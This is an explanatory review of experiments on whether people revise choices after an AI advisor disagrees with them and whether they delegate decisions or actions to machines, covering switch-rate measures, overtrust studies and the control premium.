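# Whether an AI Advisor's Disagreement Makes People Delegate Action to Machines

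## Advice, decision and execution

An AI advisor is a system that recommends an option to a person who has the power to decide. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a research review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), lists medical diagnosis, security, customer service and financial advice among the fields that use such systems. Psychologists had already studied how people take advice from one another, and AI researchers borrowed their methods to study how people take advice from machines.

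Most of this work measures whether people follow the advice. But someone or something must then carry out the chosen option, and a system that can recommend an option can often carry it out too. Are people more likely to let a machine act after it has disagreed with them? And does their readiness to go along with requests, or their general attitude toward robots and AI, predict whether they will?

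An operator at a parcel depot looks at an X-ray image of each parcel and classifies it as clear or suspect. She classifies one parcel as clear, and then an advisor, software that has analysed the same image, displays "suspect". This is a disagreement, meaning that the advisor recommends an option other than her initial choice. She must now settle on a classification, and she can either press the button that sends the parcel along one of two belts or let the system press it.

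A person may revise her classification after seeing the AI's advice. She may delegate the decision by letting the system select the classification. Or she may delegate execution by letting the system press the button, whoever selected the classification. Everyday phrases such as "relying on the AI" cover all three, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

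### The advice experiment

Most evidence on revision comes from a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). The participant, or judge, studies a problem and records an initial choice. The experimenter then reveals the advisor's answer, and the participant records a final choice, which can be the same as the first. Researchers measure the influence of the advice by comparing the two choices.

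*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that gave the advisor's role to an AI, with a surge around 2020. The design has since become nearly standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them collected a decision before showing the advice. Four, some of them within papers that also used the two-step version, showed the advice alongside the problem from the start. This one-step version records no first answer, so researchers cannot observe whether people revised it.

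*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a typical experiment. Seventy-two people recruited online used eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice trials with feedback, each participant went through 40 cases. In each case, they made a prediction, saw information from an AI model, and then chose whether their own prediction or the model's should stand. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2. The participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, so following the model was sensible on average but not obviously right in every case.

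When the options are separate categories, the usual measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements after which the person adopts the advisor's option. If the operator classifies 100 parcels, the advisor disagrees with her on 20, and she switches to its answer on 8 of those, her switch rate is 40%. Some researchers instead report agreement, the share of final answers that match the advisor's. Her agreement is 88%, which overstates her reliance because she had given the same answer on 80 of those 88 parcels before seeing the advice.

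Whether a study measures switching or agreement can change its result. In a follow-up with nine people per condition, Zhang and colleagues compared showing the model's confidence, showing an explanation of its prediction, and showing neither. The kind of information had a detectable effect on switching (p = .028) but not on agreement (p = .54). The samples are too small to settle much about confidence scores, but the results illustrate how including cases where people already agreed with the model can dilute an effect.

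Definitions also use different denominators. Raees and Papangelis describe the "switch fraction" as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Taken literally, this divides by all decisions and gives the operator 8%, while the definition used here divides by disagreements and gives 40%. Counting only disagreements misses very few changes, because people hardly ever abandon an answer that the advisor has just confirmed. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports 6 such changes in 375 cases.

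When an experiment did not record participants' initial choices, researchers can only estimate the acceptance rate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates it by comparing people who received advice with a control group who did not. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 30% of the advised group do, disagreement is 10 percentage points lower out of a possible 40, which gives an acceptance rate of 25%. Because this rate describes the whole group, it can't be used to identify which people changed their minds or to predict who will delegate action to the AI.

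For numerical answers researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the operator has to estimate how many items a container holds. She estimates 100, the advisor estimates 140, and she revises her estimate to 110. She has moved 10 of the 40 units toward the advisor's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10/40 = 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she settled halfway between the two estimates, and 1 means she adopted the advice.

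Her result would be ordinary. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual mean weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3, and Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, also found that people give more weight to their own opinion than to the advisor's. But a mean of 0.25 could come from everyone moving a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from one person in four adopting it outright while the others ignore it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice-taking in two steps. A person first declines, adopts or compromises, and only those who compromise then settle on a weight between 0 and 1. When the only options are "clear" and "suspect", nobody can compromise, so the weight in each disagreement is either 0 or 1, and the average over disagreements is the rate at which people switch to the advisor's answer.

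The formula can give meaningless results when the two estimates lie close together. If the advisor had suggested 102 and the operator had still ended at 110, her weight of advice would be 5. Researchers deal with this by discarding small gaps and trimming extreme values. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excluded gaps below five units, limited the ratios to the range from 0 to 1, and found an average weight of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI. A pooled regression on the same kind of rounds, in which large gaps count for more, put the weight at 0.55. Neither number is wrong, so a similar difference between two papers may reflect only how each calculated the weight.

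The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula divides by zero. The switch rate also excludes cases of agreement by definition. This is fine for studying revision, since agreement leaves nothing to revise toward, but it means neither measure can compare agreement with disagreement. That comparison needs an outcome that can occur in both cases, such as who presses the button.

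### Selecting an option and carrying it out

In the standard advice experiment, the participant cannot hand the action over to the AI. Raees and Papangelis note that in every approach they reviewed, the human is expected to make the final decision and stay in control rather than pass final execution to the AI. Baines and colleagues likewise limited their review to "advisory" AI, which gives input and leaves the decision to the human, and excluded "performative" AI, which acts with little or no human input.

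Engineers had separated choosing from acting well before the current wave of AI. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four classes of function:

1. Information acquisition. At the depot, the scanner produces the X-ray image.
2. Information analysis. Software works out what the image probably contains.
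3. Decision and action selection. Somebody or something picks "clear" or "suspect".
4. Action implementation. The button goes down and the parcel moves.

Each function can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can have a different level of automation for each. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) retells one of the model's own examples, the ground proximity warning in an aircraft cockpit. When the aircraft is flying into the ground, the system plays the words "pull up!" It rates level 4 on action selection because it suggests one alternative, but it executes nothing, so the pilot has to pull up. In a lift, the passenger selects the floor and the machinery does all the moving. A high degree of automation in either selection or implementation therefore implies nothing about the degree in the other.

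*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) makes the same separation in its notation, with one variable for the action the human selects, another for the action the automated module selects, and a third for the action that takes place. Depending on the set-up, the human's selection, the machine's selection, or both jointly determine the third variable.

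For the operator and her disputed parcel, then, there are two things to record: whose option goes through, and who acts.

| | The operator presses the button | The system presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| **Her initial choice goes through ("clear")** | She keeps "clear" and presses it. She neither revises nor delegates. | She keeps "clear" and has the system press it. She delegates execution alone. |
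| **The advisor's option goes through ("suspect")** | She switches to "suspect" and presses it. She revises without delegating. | The system presses "suspect". Either she switched and then delegated execution, or she left the decision to the system as well. |

To tell the cells apart, a researcher has to record both switching, which distinguishes the rows, and whether the system pressed the button, which distinguishes the columns. Even then, the bottom right cell is ambiguous. The operator may have come to believe that the parcel was suspect and seen no reason to press the button herself, or she may still have thought it clear, or stopped thinking about it, and let the software decide. The depot's log would be identical in either case. To separate them, the experimenter has to collect a final classification before offering the handover.

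The table also treats handing over as an action by the operator. Baines and colleagues mention an intermediate kind of AI, which acts unless and until its human overseer overrides it. If the depot's system presses the button after ten seconds of silence, an operator who does nothing has handed over, even if they just weren't paying attention. Handover rates therefore measure different things in a system that waits for permission and in one that acts unless vetoed.

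### The terms of the handover

"Letting the system press the button" still leaves open which decision the system will carry out. It might execute the operator's option, entering "clear" even though its own analysis came out as "suspect". It might execute its own recommendation. Or it might make a new decision after analysing the image again or taking a second scan, in which case the operator cannot be sure what she is authorising.

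Existing measures of delegation mostly involve handing over the decision. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), which surveys measures of reliance, attributes to Chiang and colleagues a "delegation" metric that counts how often people let an AI system make the decision for them entirely. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar in half of the conditions of their main experiment, where participants had to choose whether to use the model's prediction without ever seeing it. For participants, this is much like delegating to a system that decides afresh, because they commit before knowing the answer. The rate of choosing the model did not differ detectably between these blind conditions and those with a visible prediction (p = .64). This comparison is hard to interpret, however, because the blind rate is a share of all trials and the visible rate is a share of disagreements only. The experiment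 also involved no action beyond recording an answer.

The same experiment shows why data on switching cannot simply be reused. Whenever a participant's prediction matched a visible prediction from the model, the software treated the shared answer as final. Participants could choose whether to switch only after a disagreement, so there is no switching rate under agreement for comparison.

People seem to treat authorising a system to act as a bigger step than asking it for advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 participants read three AI advisors' replies to everyday dilemmas and then considered six new tasks, such as making an apology or screening job candidates. For each task, they said which advisor, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them. They chose "none" in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38%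 of those about acting. The tasks were hypothetical, and participants did not see how the advisors would handle them, so permission to act covered both the decision and its execution. The 26-point gap could reflect reluctance to give up either.

The terms of delegation matter most when the advisor disagrees with the operator. An operator might be willing to let the system act half the time, provided it takes the action she wants, and might switch to the advisor's classification in 40% of disagreements. If the system executes only its own recommendation, she hands over 50% of the time when they agree. When the system recommends "suspect" and she initially disagrees, she hands over only if she first switches to "suspect", so the rate falls to 40% of 50%, or 20%. This 30-point drop comes entirely from her rejecting the recommendation, since her willingness to let a machine act is unchanged.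 If the system instead executes her final classification, this distortion disappears, and any remaining difference concerns the act of handing over. A system that decides afresh falls between these cases, because a recommendation of "suspect" strongly suggests what it will choose the second time.

Image difficulty is another possible confound. Zhang and colleagues found that cases where their model had low confidence were also harder for people, and that people and the model seldom disagreed when its confidence was high. Disagreements are therefore more common in difficult cases. An operator who likes to pass difficult parcels to the machine would delegate more often after disagreements even if the advisor's answer had no influence on her. An experimenter can rule this out by randomizing, for the same set of images, whether the advice matches the operator's initial choice.

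The question is whether the operator is more likely to delegate execution when the AI advisor disagrees with her than when it agrees, with the images, the terms of handover and the default kept the same in both cases.

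## Whether people change their choice when an AI contradicts it

Whether the operator should switch after a disagreement depends on how often she and the advisor are right. Suppose she classifies 70% of parcels correctly, the advisor classifies 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. She alone is right on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of parcels, and the advisor alone is right on 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, so they disagree on 38%. When they disagree, her chance of being right is 0.14 / 0.38, or 37%, so she should switch.

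Now suppose the advisor guesses at random. It contradicts half of her correct classifications and half of her wrong ones, so she is still right in 70% of disagreements and should ignore it. If p is her accuracy and q is the advisor's, the general rule for two options is:

odds that she is right after a disagreement = p / (1 − p) × (1 − q) / q

These odds are below 1 when q is greater than p, so she should side with whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

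Errors are rarely independent, because a blurred image is hard for people and software alike. If the accuracies stay the same but she and the advisor are both right on 65% of parcels, rather than the 56% that independence would give, she alone is right on 5% and the advisor alone on 15%. Her chance of being right when they disagree then drops to 25%. Shared errors make disagreements rarer, but they also make the less accurate party more likely to be wrong when one occurs.

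Her accuracy also varies from parcel to parcel. Half the images might be clear, with her getting 90% of them right, and half blurred, with her getting 50% right. If the advisor gets 80% of both right, she should keep her answer on the clear images and switch on the blurred ones. Her final accuracy would then be 85%, better than either of them alone, and she would switch in 66% of disagreements. So a switch rate can't by itself show whether people rely too much on advice.

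A person usually won't know how accurate the advisor is. For a single disagreement, she can use the average of the accuracies she thinks possible. If she believes the advisor is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing, she should treat it as 75% accurate and switch. It can therefore be reasonable to follow a worthless advisor, as long as she had grounds to expect a better one.

### How often people switch

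Some of the highest switch rates come from a simulated drone mission. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 undergraduates a series of eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each. Half the images carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. A human-like robot gave its answer, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Each person did this 12 times. The robot could not process images, and a script made it disagree on half the trials, regardless of the correct answer.

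Participants changed their answer after 58.3% of disagreements with the robot but only 1.2% of agreements, so a second chance to answer does not explain the switching. In a second experiment, 423 American adults online switched after 67.3% of disagreements. First answers had been right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online. After a disagreement, accuracy fell to 53.8% in the laboratory and 41.3% online, the latter below the 50% expected from guessing.

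The evidence conflicts on whether participants switched more often when their first answer was wrong. Random disagreement should fall equally often on right and wrong answers. On that assumption, the laboratory percentages imply that people abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, while the online percentages imply about 70% and 62% respectively. Yet Holbrook and colleagues report from their regressions that people switched more often after wrong answers in both experiments. It is therefore unclear how much their own memory of the images protected them from being swayed by the random disagreement.

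The participants' mistake was in what they believed about the robot. It had introduced itself as programmed for this kind of imagery but fallible, and it agreed with them on the practice trial. They were never told who was right. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have inferred a fault from how often the robot disagreed, but 12 trials provide little evidence of one. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with an independent, 80% accurate advisor on about 37% of trials, or four to five out of 12. Six disagreements are only about one and a half times as likely from an advisor that is guessing as from one that is 80% accurate.

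The journal received this work in October 2023, when people had much less experience with AI assistants than they have now. Two papers published in 2026 report less switching, but they used different tasks. One of their surveys took place in 2022, so not all of their data are newer.

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments. In one, 52 people looked at two patches of visual noise and chose the one that contained a faint striped pattern. The software first adjusted the faintness until each person was right roughly 60% to 75% of the time. In the main part, participants made a choice, saw advice from either "another participant" or "a computer algorithm", and could then reverse their choice. The advice contradicted them on 36.1% of trials, and they reversed 29.5% of those choices.

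These advisors were designed to be about as accurate as the participants, so when the two disagreed, each should have been about equally likely to be right on average. Participants kept most of their answers, and switching more often would have made little difference to their average accuracy. The best strategy would have been to switch on the trials where they felt least sure.

Colombatto and Fleming also report that people switched more often for the algorithm than for the other person, even though both gave equally accurate advice. This result needs checking against the raw data, which are public, because the averages from their statistical model, 1.87 for the algorithm and 0.45 for the person in log-odds, correspond to switch rates of 87% and 61%, far above the overall 29.5%. If the averages are instead for keeping the first choice, the switch rates would be 13% and 39%, which are much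 closer to the overall rate but reverse the comparison. However, participants rated the algorithm as more trustworthy, which fits the reported direction.

At first sight, people seemed to change their choices even less in an aircraft identification task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shapes of its wings and tail. On most trials, an AI or a human analyst then recommended a classification, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could revise their own.

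On the easier trials, where respondents could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both percentages seem to count more trials than those where the AI disagreed with the respondent. The public sample completed about 3,500 easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so roughly 1,560 trials should have included it. The public's percentage is based on 1,592 trials, so it appears to cover nearly all the AI trials, even those where the AI was right or had given the same answer as the respondent.

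Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the trials with wrong AI advice, which estimated the chance of following that advice at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets. These figures still seem to include trials on which the respondent had already made the same mistake as the AI. In practice rounds, the public had been right 52% of the time and cadets 77%. If they were about as accurate on the easier trials, they would have followed the wrong advice in roughly 35% and 11% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they allow a fairer comparison with the other experiments.

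The same counting problem affects the finding that people rejected correct AI advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct advice 718 times, or in 45.1% of the 1,592 trials. Only about half of those trials should have had correct advice, so people would have had to reject around 90% of it. Kahn and colleagues probably counted everyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, including people whose first answer was already correct. If so, the count does not reliably measure resistance to good advice.

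### When there is no agreed correct answer

The benchmark compares two accuracies, so it needs a correct answer. People may not agree on the correct answer to a moral dilemma, but an advisor can still give them a reason to reconsider. Wolff (2026) tested this with 356 participants and four dilemmas in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. Two of the dilemmas were everyday conflicts between helping others and helping oneself, and two were sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves five.

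Participants chose between two options, then read two sentences of advice that supported or opposed their choice. The advice was labeled as coming from ChatGPT or from an earlier participant, with the same wording under both labels. Participants then indicated on a 101-point slider which option they would choose if they decided again, and Wolff counted an answer on the other option's side of the midpoint as a change. Because the first choice had no slider, this method can't detect someone who became less certain but stayed on the same side.

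First choices were fairly stable, but people were less consistent after opposing advice than after supportive advice. In an everyday dilemma, advice moved people more easily from a selfish choice to an altruistic one than the reverse. In the sacrificial dilemmas, it more easily moved people who had chosen to sacrifice one person to save more toward refusing to kill. Those who had first refused often dismissed advice to sacrifice someone.

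The odds ratio in the sacrificial dilemmas was very large (8.60), but Wolff cautions against treating this as a large change in behaviour. Almost nobody in the comparison group changed their choice, and when one group's rate is close to zero, even a modest rate in the other produces a large ratio.

Wolff found no reliable difference between the ChatGPT label and the human label. The best predictor of a change was how helpful the participant found the advice. But participants rated helpfulness at the same stage as they gave their second decision, so the ratings may have been a result of changing their minds rather than a cause.

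Wolff also cites research by Rebholz and Hütter (2022) in which advice carried less weight when it came after a decision than when it came before. People may therefore be less influenced by advice if they record an initial choice before seeing it.

### Why the rates differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so the gaps between their switch rates do not reveal which difference matters.

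| Experiment | Task | Correct answer? | What people knew of the advisor's accuracy | Change after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | Recall a briefly shown symbol | Yes, but no way to check it | The robot called itself fallible; no feedback | 58.3% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | Same | Same | Same | 67.3% |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Find a faint pattern | Yes | No accuracy figure; periodic feedback on their own revised answers | 29.5% |
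| Kahn and colleagues, public | Identify an aircraft | Yes, with a guide to check it | A description of how much testing the advisor had undergone | About 35% after wrong AI advice (estimate) |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Same | Same | Same | About 11% after wrong AI advice (estimate) |
| Wolff | Decide a moral dilemma | No agreed answer | Only the ChatGPT or human label | More change than after supportive advice |

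The best-supported explanation is that people switch because they are unsure of their own answer. In the laboratory drone experiment, participants who kept their answer after a disagreement had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. The online averages were 67 and 50. These are correlations, but Colombatto and Fleming varied difficulty directly by making the pattern fainter or clearer, and report more switching on the harder trials. This matches the benchmark, under which people should defer where their own accuracy is lowest.

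It may also explain part of the gap between experiments. Participants in the drone task had to rely on their memory of a symbol shown for 650 milliseconds, while those identifying aircraft could see enough detail on the easier trials to work out the answer. But nobody has tested the two tasks with the same advisor and the same participants, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Kahn and colleagues tested more directly whether beliefs about the advisor's accuracy matter, by randomly describing each advisor as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. Cadets switched on 8.5% of trials with the well-tested advisor and 4.6% with the other, a statistically significant difference. The public's rates were nearly identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. But the description did make a significant difference in the larger survey from which this public sample came, which included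 respondents of all ages and education levels.

(The overall rates in this study need some care. The text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while the summary tables give 14% and 23%. Either way, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.)

Holbrook and colleagues offer weaker evidence of the same kind. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent switched to its answer more often. Online participants also rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If they believed this during the task, switching was reasonable. The researchers conclude that people deferred at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not simply to conform. But participants gave these ratings after the mission, so those who had switched often had a motive to rate the robot as intelligent.

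Social pressure from a human-like machine seems to explain little of the switching. In the laboratory, whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no detectable difference. Online, participants switched after 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 68.9% with a talking machine that had no human form. The rate was only a few percentage points lower, at 65.1%, with a less responsive version that did not speak during the mission and displayed its answers in a text box.

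Evidence is mixed on whether people defer to an AI because it is an AI. Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human advice in either sample, and Wolff found none after an initial moral choice. In another experiment in the dissertation, 361 participants saw an AI and a human recommend opposite options, and their choices did not measurably depend on which advisor backed which option. That experiment recorded no initial choice, so it did not measure whether participants changed their choice. Only Colombatto and Fleming report a preference for the algorithm, and their result carries the statistical puzzle already described.

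Their explanation is that people overestimate how confident an algorithm is. In most of their experiments, participants watched a person or a machine make decisions and judged how confident it seemed. When the task was to find a visual pattern, they rated a robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 on average and a person's at 46, although both performed identically. The gap shrank to four points for questions about which country had the larger population. Ratings did not differ significantly overall for judgments about the emotion on a face.

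Colombatto and Fleming then tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause these impressions. Fifty-seven participants watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. When both were then right about 65% of the time, participants still judged the formerly better one to be more confident (58.9 against 55.1). This establishes a link from believed accuracy to perceived confidence. The link from perceived confidence to switching is a conjecture, because the experiment on switching did not measure how confident the advisor seemed.

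Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets harder to mislead, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets had much more reason to trust themselves, since they had been right on 77% of the practice trials. The public had been right on 52%, barely better than guessing, so almost any competent advisor would have been worth following. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and views of AI, but five practice trials are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, and the public took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common.

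People may also respond differently to disagreement when a question has a correct answer, but these experiments do not isolate that effect. Wolff varied the moral content of the advice, and his results suggest that people are more willing to move toward a choice that others would approve of. The drone experiments offer a faint parallel, since participants were less willing to change their answer after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. In both cases, people resisted advice that favoured killing, which could help explain why they switch more in some disagreements than in others.

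### Confidence after a disagreement

A disagreement should also affect how sure people are of their final answer. If the operator who is right 70% of the time agrees with the advisor who is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, her confidence should rise from 70% to 90%. If they disagree, her confidence should be 37% if she keeps her answer and 63% if she switches, so even when switching is the right decision, she should be less sure than she was before she saw the advice.

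A person who was only guessing starts at 50% confidence and should be 80% confident after switching to the same advisor's answer. Whether confidence should rise or fall after a switch therefore depends on how uncertain the person was at first.

Holbrook and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence before and after the robot answered, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). These ratings are not probabilities, but the direction of change is informative. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident in both experiments. When it disagreed and they kept their answer, their confidence fell by 9.5 points in the laboratory and 8.4 online. Participants who switched in the laboratory were as confident in the robot's answer as they had been in their own, at about 48 for both. Among those who switched online, confidence rose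 from 50 to 54.

These changes in confidence would be sensible if the advisor were competent, but the robot's advice was random, so it should not have affected confidence at all. Yet people became considerably surer when the robot agreed with them, and those who correctly kept their answer when it disagreed became less confident in that answer.

How the robot communicated made a small difference. Online participants who kept their answer lost 10.6 points after the talking humanoid disagreed and 7.1 after the text-only machine did. Those who switched gained 2.6 points with the humanoid and 6.8 with the text-only machine. So the more expressive robot unsettled people slightly more when they kept their answer, but it did not make them more comfortable about switching.

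### Who carried out the choice

None of these experiments let participants delegate the action to a machine, so those who switched were revising their own choice. Participants looking for faint patterns pressed a key to keep or reverse their choice, those identifying aircraft entered a final classification, and those considering moral dilemmas moved a slider.

Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people may delegate tasks more often to systems that seem confident, but they did not give participants the option to delegate. Even if people often switch their choice when an AI disagrees, that does not establish that they would let it act for them.

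The drone mission comes closest, because it separated identifying the target from firing the missile. The aircraft flew itself to each destination, so participants had no choice about automating the flight, but they decided for themselves whether to fire. After the robot disagreed, they acted against their own first identification in 61.9% of laboratory cases and 66.7% of online cases, for example by withdrawing from a target they had first identified as an enemy.

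In the laboratory, this was slightly above the 58.3% who had switched their identification. The robot repeated its view just before the missile decision, so some participants may have given way only at the second objection. Others may have still answered "enemy" but been unwilling to fire. Either way, the robot influenced what participants did but did not act for them. To measure whether people would delegate the action, the experimenters would have had to add the option of letting the robot fire.

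## Why people let a machine act for them, and why they refuse

The parcel operator may want to hand her work to the system before it has disagreed with her. She may think it classifies parcels better than she does, or be glad to share the blame if a dangerous one gets through. She may also refuse a system she knows to be better because she wants to do the job herself. A disagreement could change her decision by affecting any of these motives, so it helps to know how strong each one is when there is no disagreement.

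### Expected accuracy

If the operator cares only about classifying correctly, she should delegate the decision whenever she thinks the system is more accurate than she is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how delegation depends on such beliefs. They paid 240 American adults to do three tasks with a simulated AI assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. Choosing the AI delegated both the decision and its execution, because the AI picked the answer and the participant had nothing left to do.

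The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On grammar, where a sentence was either correct or incorrect, guessing at random would have been more accurate than delegating.

After each round, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability. Biswas and colleagues used these ratings to predict the next choice with a logistic regression, in which each coefficient is a change in the log-odds of delegating. With belief in the AI's accuracy as the only rating in the model, its coefficient was 1.82 for a move from one end of the scale to the other. With both ratings included, the coefficients were 1.92 for belief in the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence. (The paper's introduction describes self-confidence as irrelevant once beliefs are taken into account, but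 the regression gives it a clear independent effect.)

For someone who delegates in half of all rounds, the model predicts that a 10-point rise in her belief in the AI would increase delegation to 55%. A 10-point rise in her self-confidence would instead reduce it to 46%, and if both rose together, she would delegate in 51% of rounds. People therefore seem to compare the AI with themselves, as they should. But someone who cared only about accuracy, and whose ratings were exact, would switch from never delegating to always delegating once she rated the AI above herself. The measured response is far more gradual. Imprecise ratings could explain some of this, and so could pooling people with different habits.

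Delegation also varied by task. In the model that leaves out self-confidence, among people with the same belief in the AI, the odds of delegating were 2.3 times as high on travel as on grammar, and 3.2 times as high on pictures as on grammar. Planning a trip is more work than judging a sentence, so some participants may have delegated to save effort. They may also have felt less capable on travel and pictures than on grammar. The experiment can't separate these explanations from each other or from the AI's accuracy, because each accuracy level appeared in only one task.

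People were also slow to learn how good the AI was. Before each task, participants predicted how they would revise their belief after one correct or one incorrect answer. From this the researchers worked out how firmly each person held the belief, expressed as a number n of imaginary earlier observations. Bayes' rule then gives the revision that a person should make after the AI's t-th answer:

required change = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

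The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 60% with n = 9 should lower her belief by 0.6/10, or 6 percentage points, if the first answer is wrong. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as they should have (0.52 in the main analysis). An operator who learns this slowly will take too long to stop delegating to a bad system or to start delegating to a good one.

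Biswas and colleagues report that people carry their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. People whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 points higher. When the researchers looked only at changes within the same person, this fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, so much of the link may come from some people being more optimistic about AI in every task. Because the tasks came in random order, comparing people by the AI they had just used gives a cleaner test. Those who had just worked with the 90% accurate AI started the next task about 5 points more optimistic than those who had just worked with the 30% accurate one. Using the coefficient of 1.82, that difference would raise delegation only from 50% to about 52%.

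### The value of control

Some people keep a task even when they expect someone else to do it better. Economists use the term control premium for the expected earnings that a person will give up to keep a decision in her own hands. Suppose a correct classification earns the operator $10, the system is right 80% of the time and she is right 60% of the time. The system's classification is worth $8 to her on average and her own is worth $6, so delegating would earn her $2 more. If she values control at $3, she keeps the task. If she values it at $1, she hands it over. In general, she delegates when

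prize × (system's accuracy − her accuracy) > value of control

If the prize is $10, a person who values control at $3 will delegate only if the system's chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points higher than her own.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured this value in *The Control Premium*. Participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given their beliefs about who would be right, they would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they bet on themselves in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. For the operator, who can expect $8 from the system, the same percentages come to between $0.64 and $1.20, so a $2 advantage would persuade a person with an average premium to delegate. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision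 Rights*, likewise found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

Both experiments involved delegating a decision to another person, so they do not show how much people value pressing the button themselves. That value could matter a great deal when the system executes the operator's own final choice. If she has settled on "clear", the system will enter "clear", so its accuracy at classifying parcels no longer gives her a reason to delegate. A slight preference for acting herself or a small saving of effort could then be enough to decide whether she delegates.

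In a bargaining experiment, people strongly preferred AI help that left them the final say. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. In one game, players could call on an Advisor, which proposed a move that they could accept or change. In another, a Coach commented on a move that they had drafted. In the third, a Delegate chose and made the move, and the player could not veto it. The same language model powered all three, and players could always act alone instead.

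If they played again, 44.0% of participants said they would choose the Advisor, 19.3% the Delegate, 15.2% the Coach and 21.4% no help. One participant who preferred the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Another, who preferred the Delegate, wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

Zhu and colleagues interpret the preference for the Advisor as a control premium, but they did not measure one. That would have required knowing how much participants thought they were giving up, and the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played. The Advisor also had practical advantages. Players could change its proposals before submitting them, though they submitted 70.6% of those they requested unchanged. Accepted offers that began with the Advisor created almost as much value for the two traders as those made by the Delegate (3.20 against 3.29). So a player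 who did not care about control might still choose the Advisor, because it offered much the same moves plus a chance to catch a bad one, although checking took effort.

It is also unclear how much the players lost by preferring the Advisor. Groups with access to the Delegate gained about 16% more from trading than groups without AI, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = .033 before, .10 after). The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so access to AI was not randomly assigned.

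Players' use of the Delegate and the Advisor differed less than their stated preferences. When the Delegate was the only help available, players used it for 48.5% of their offers, not far below the 54.9% for the Advisor. Many people will let a machine act when the alternative is no help, but would rather approve its moves when they can. The operator's willingness to delegate may likewise depend on what else the depot's software lets her do.

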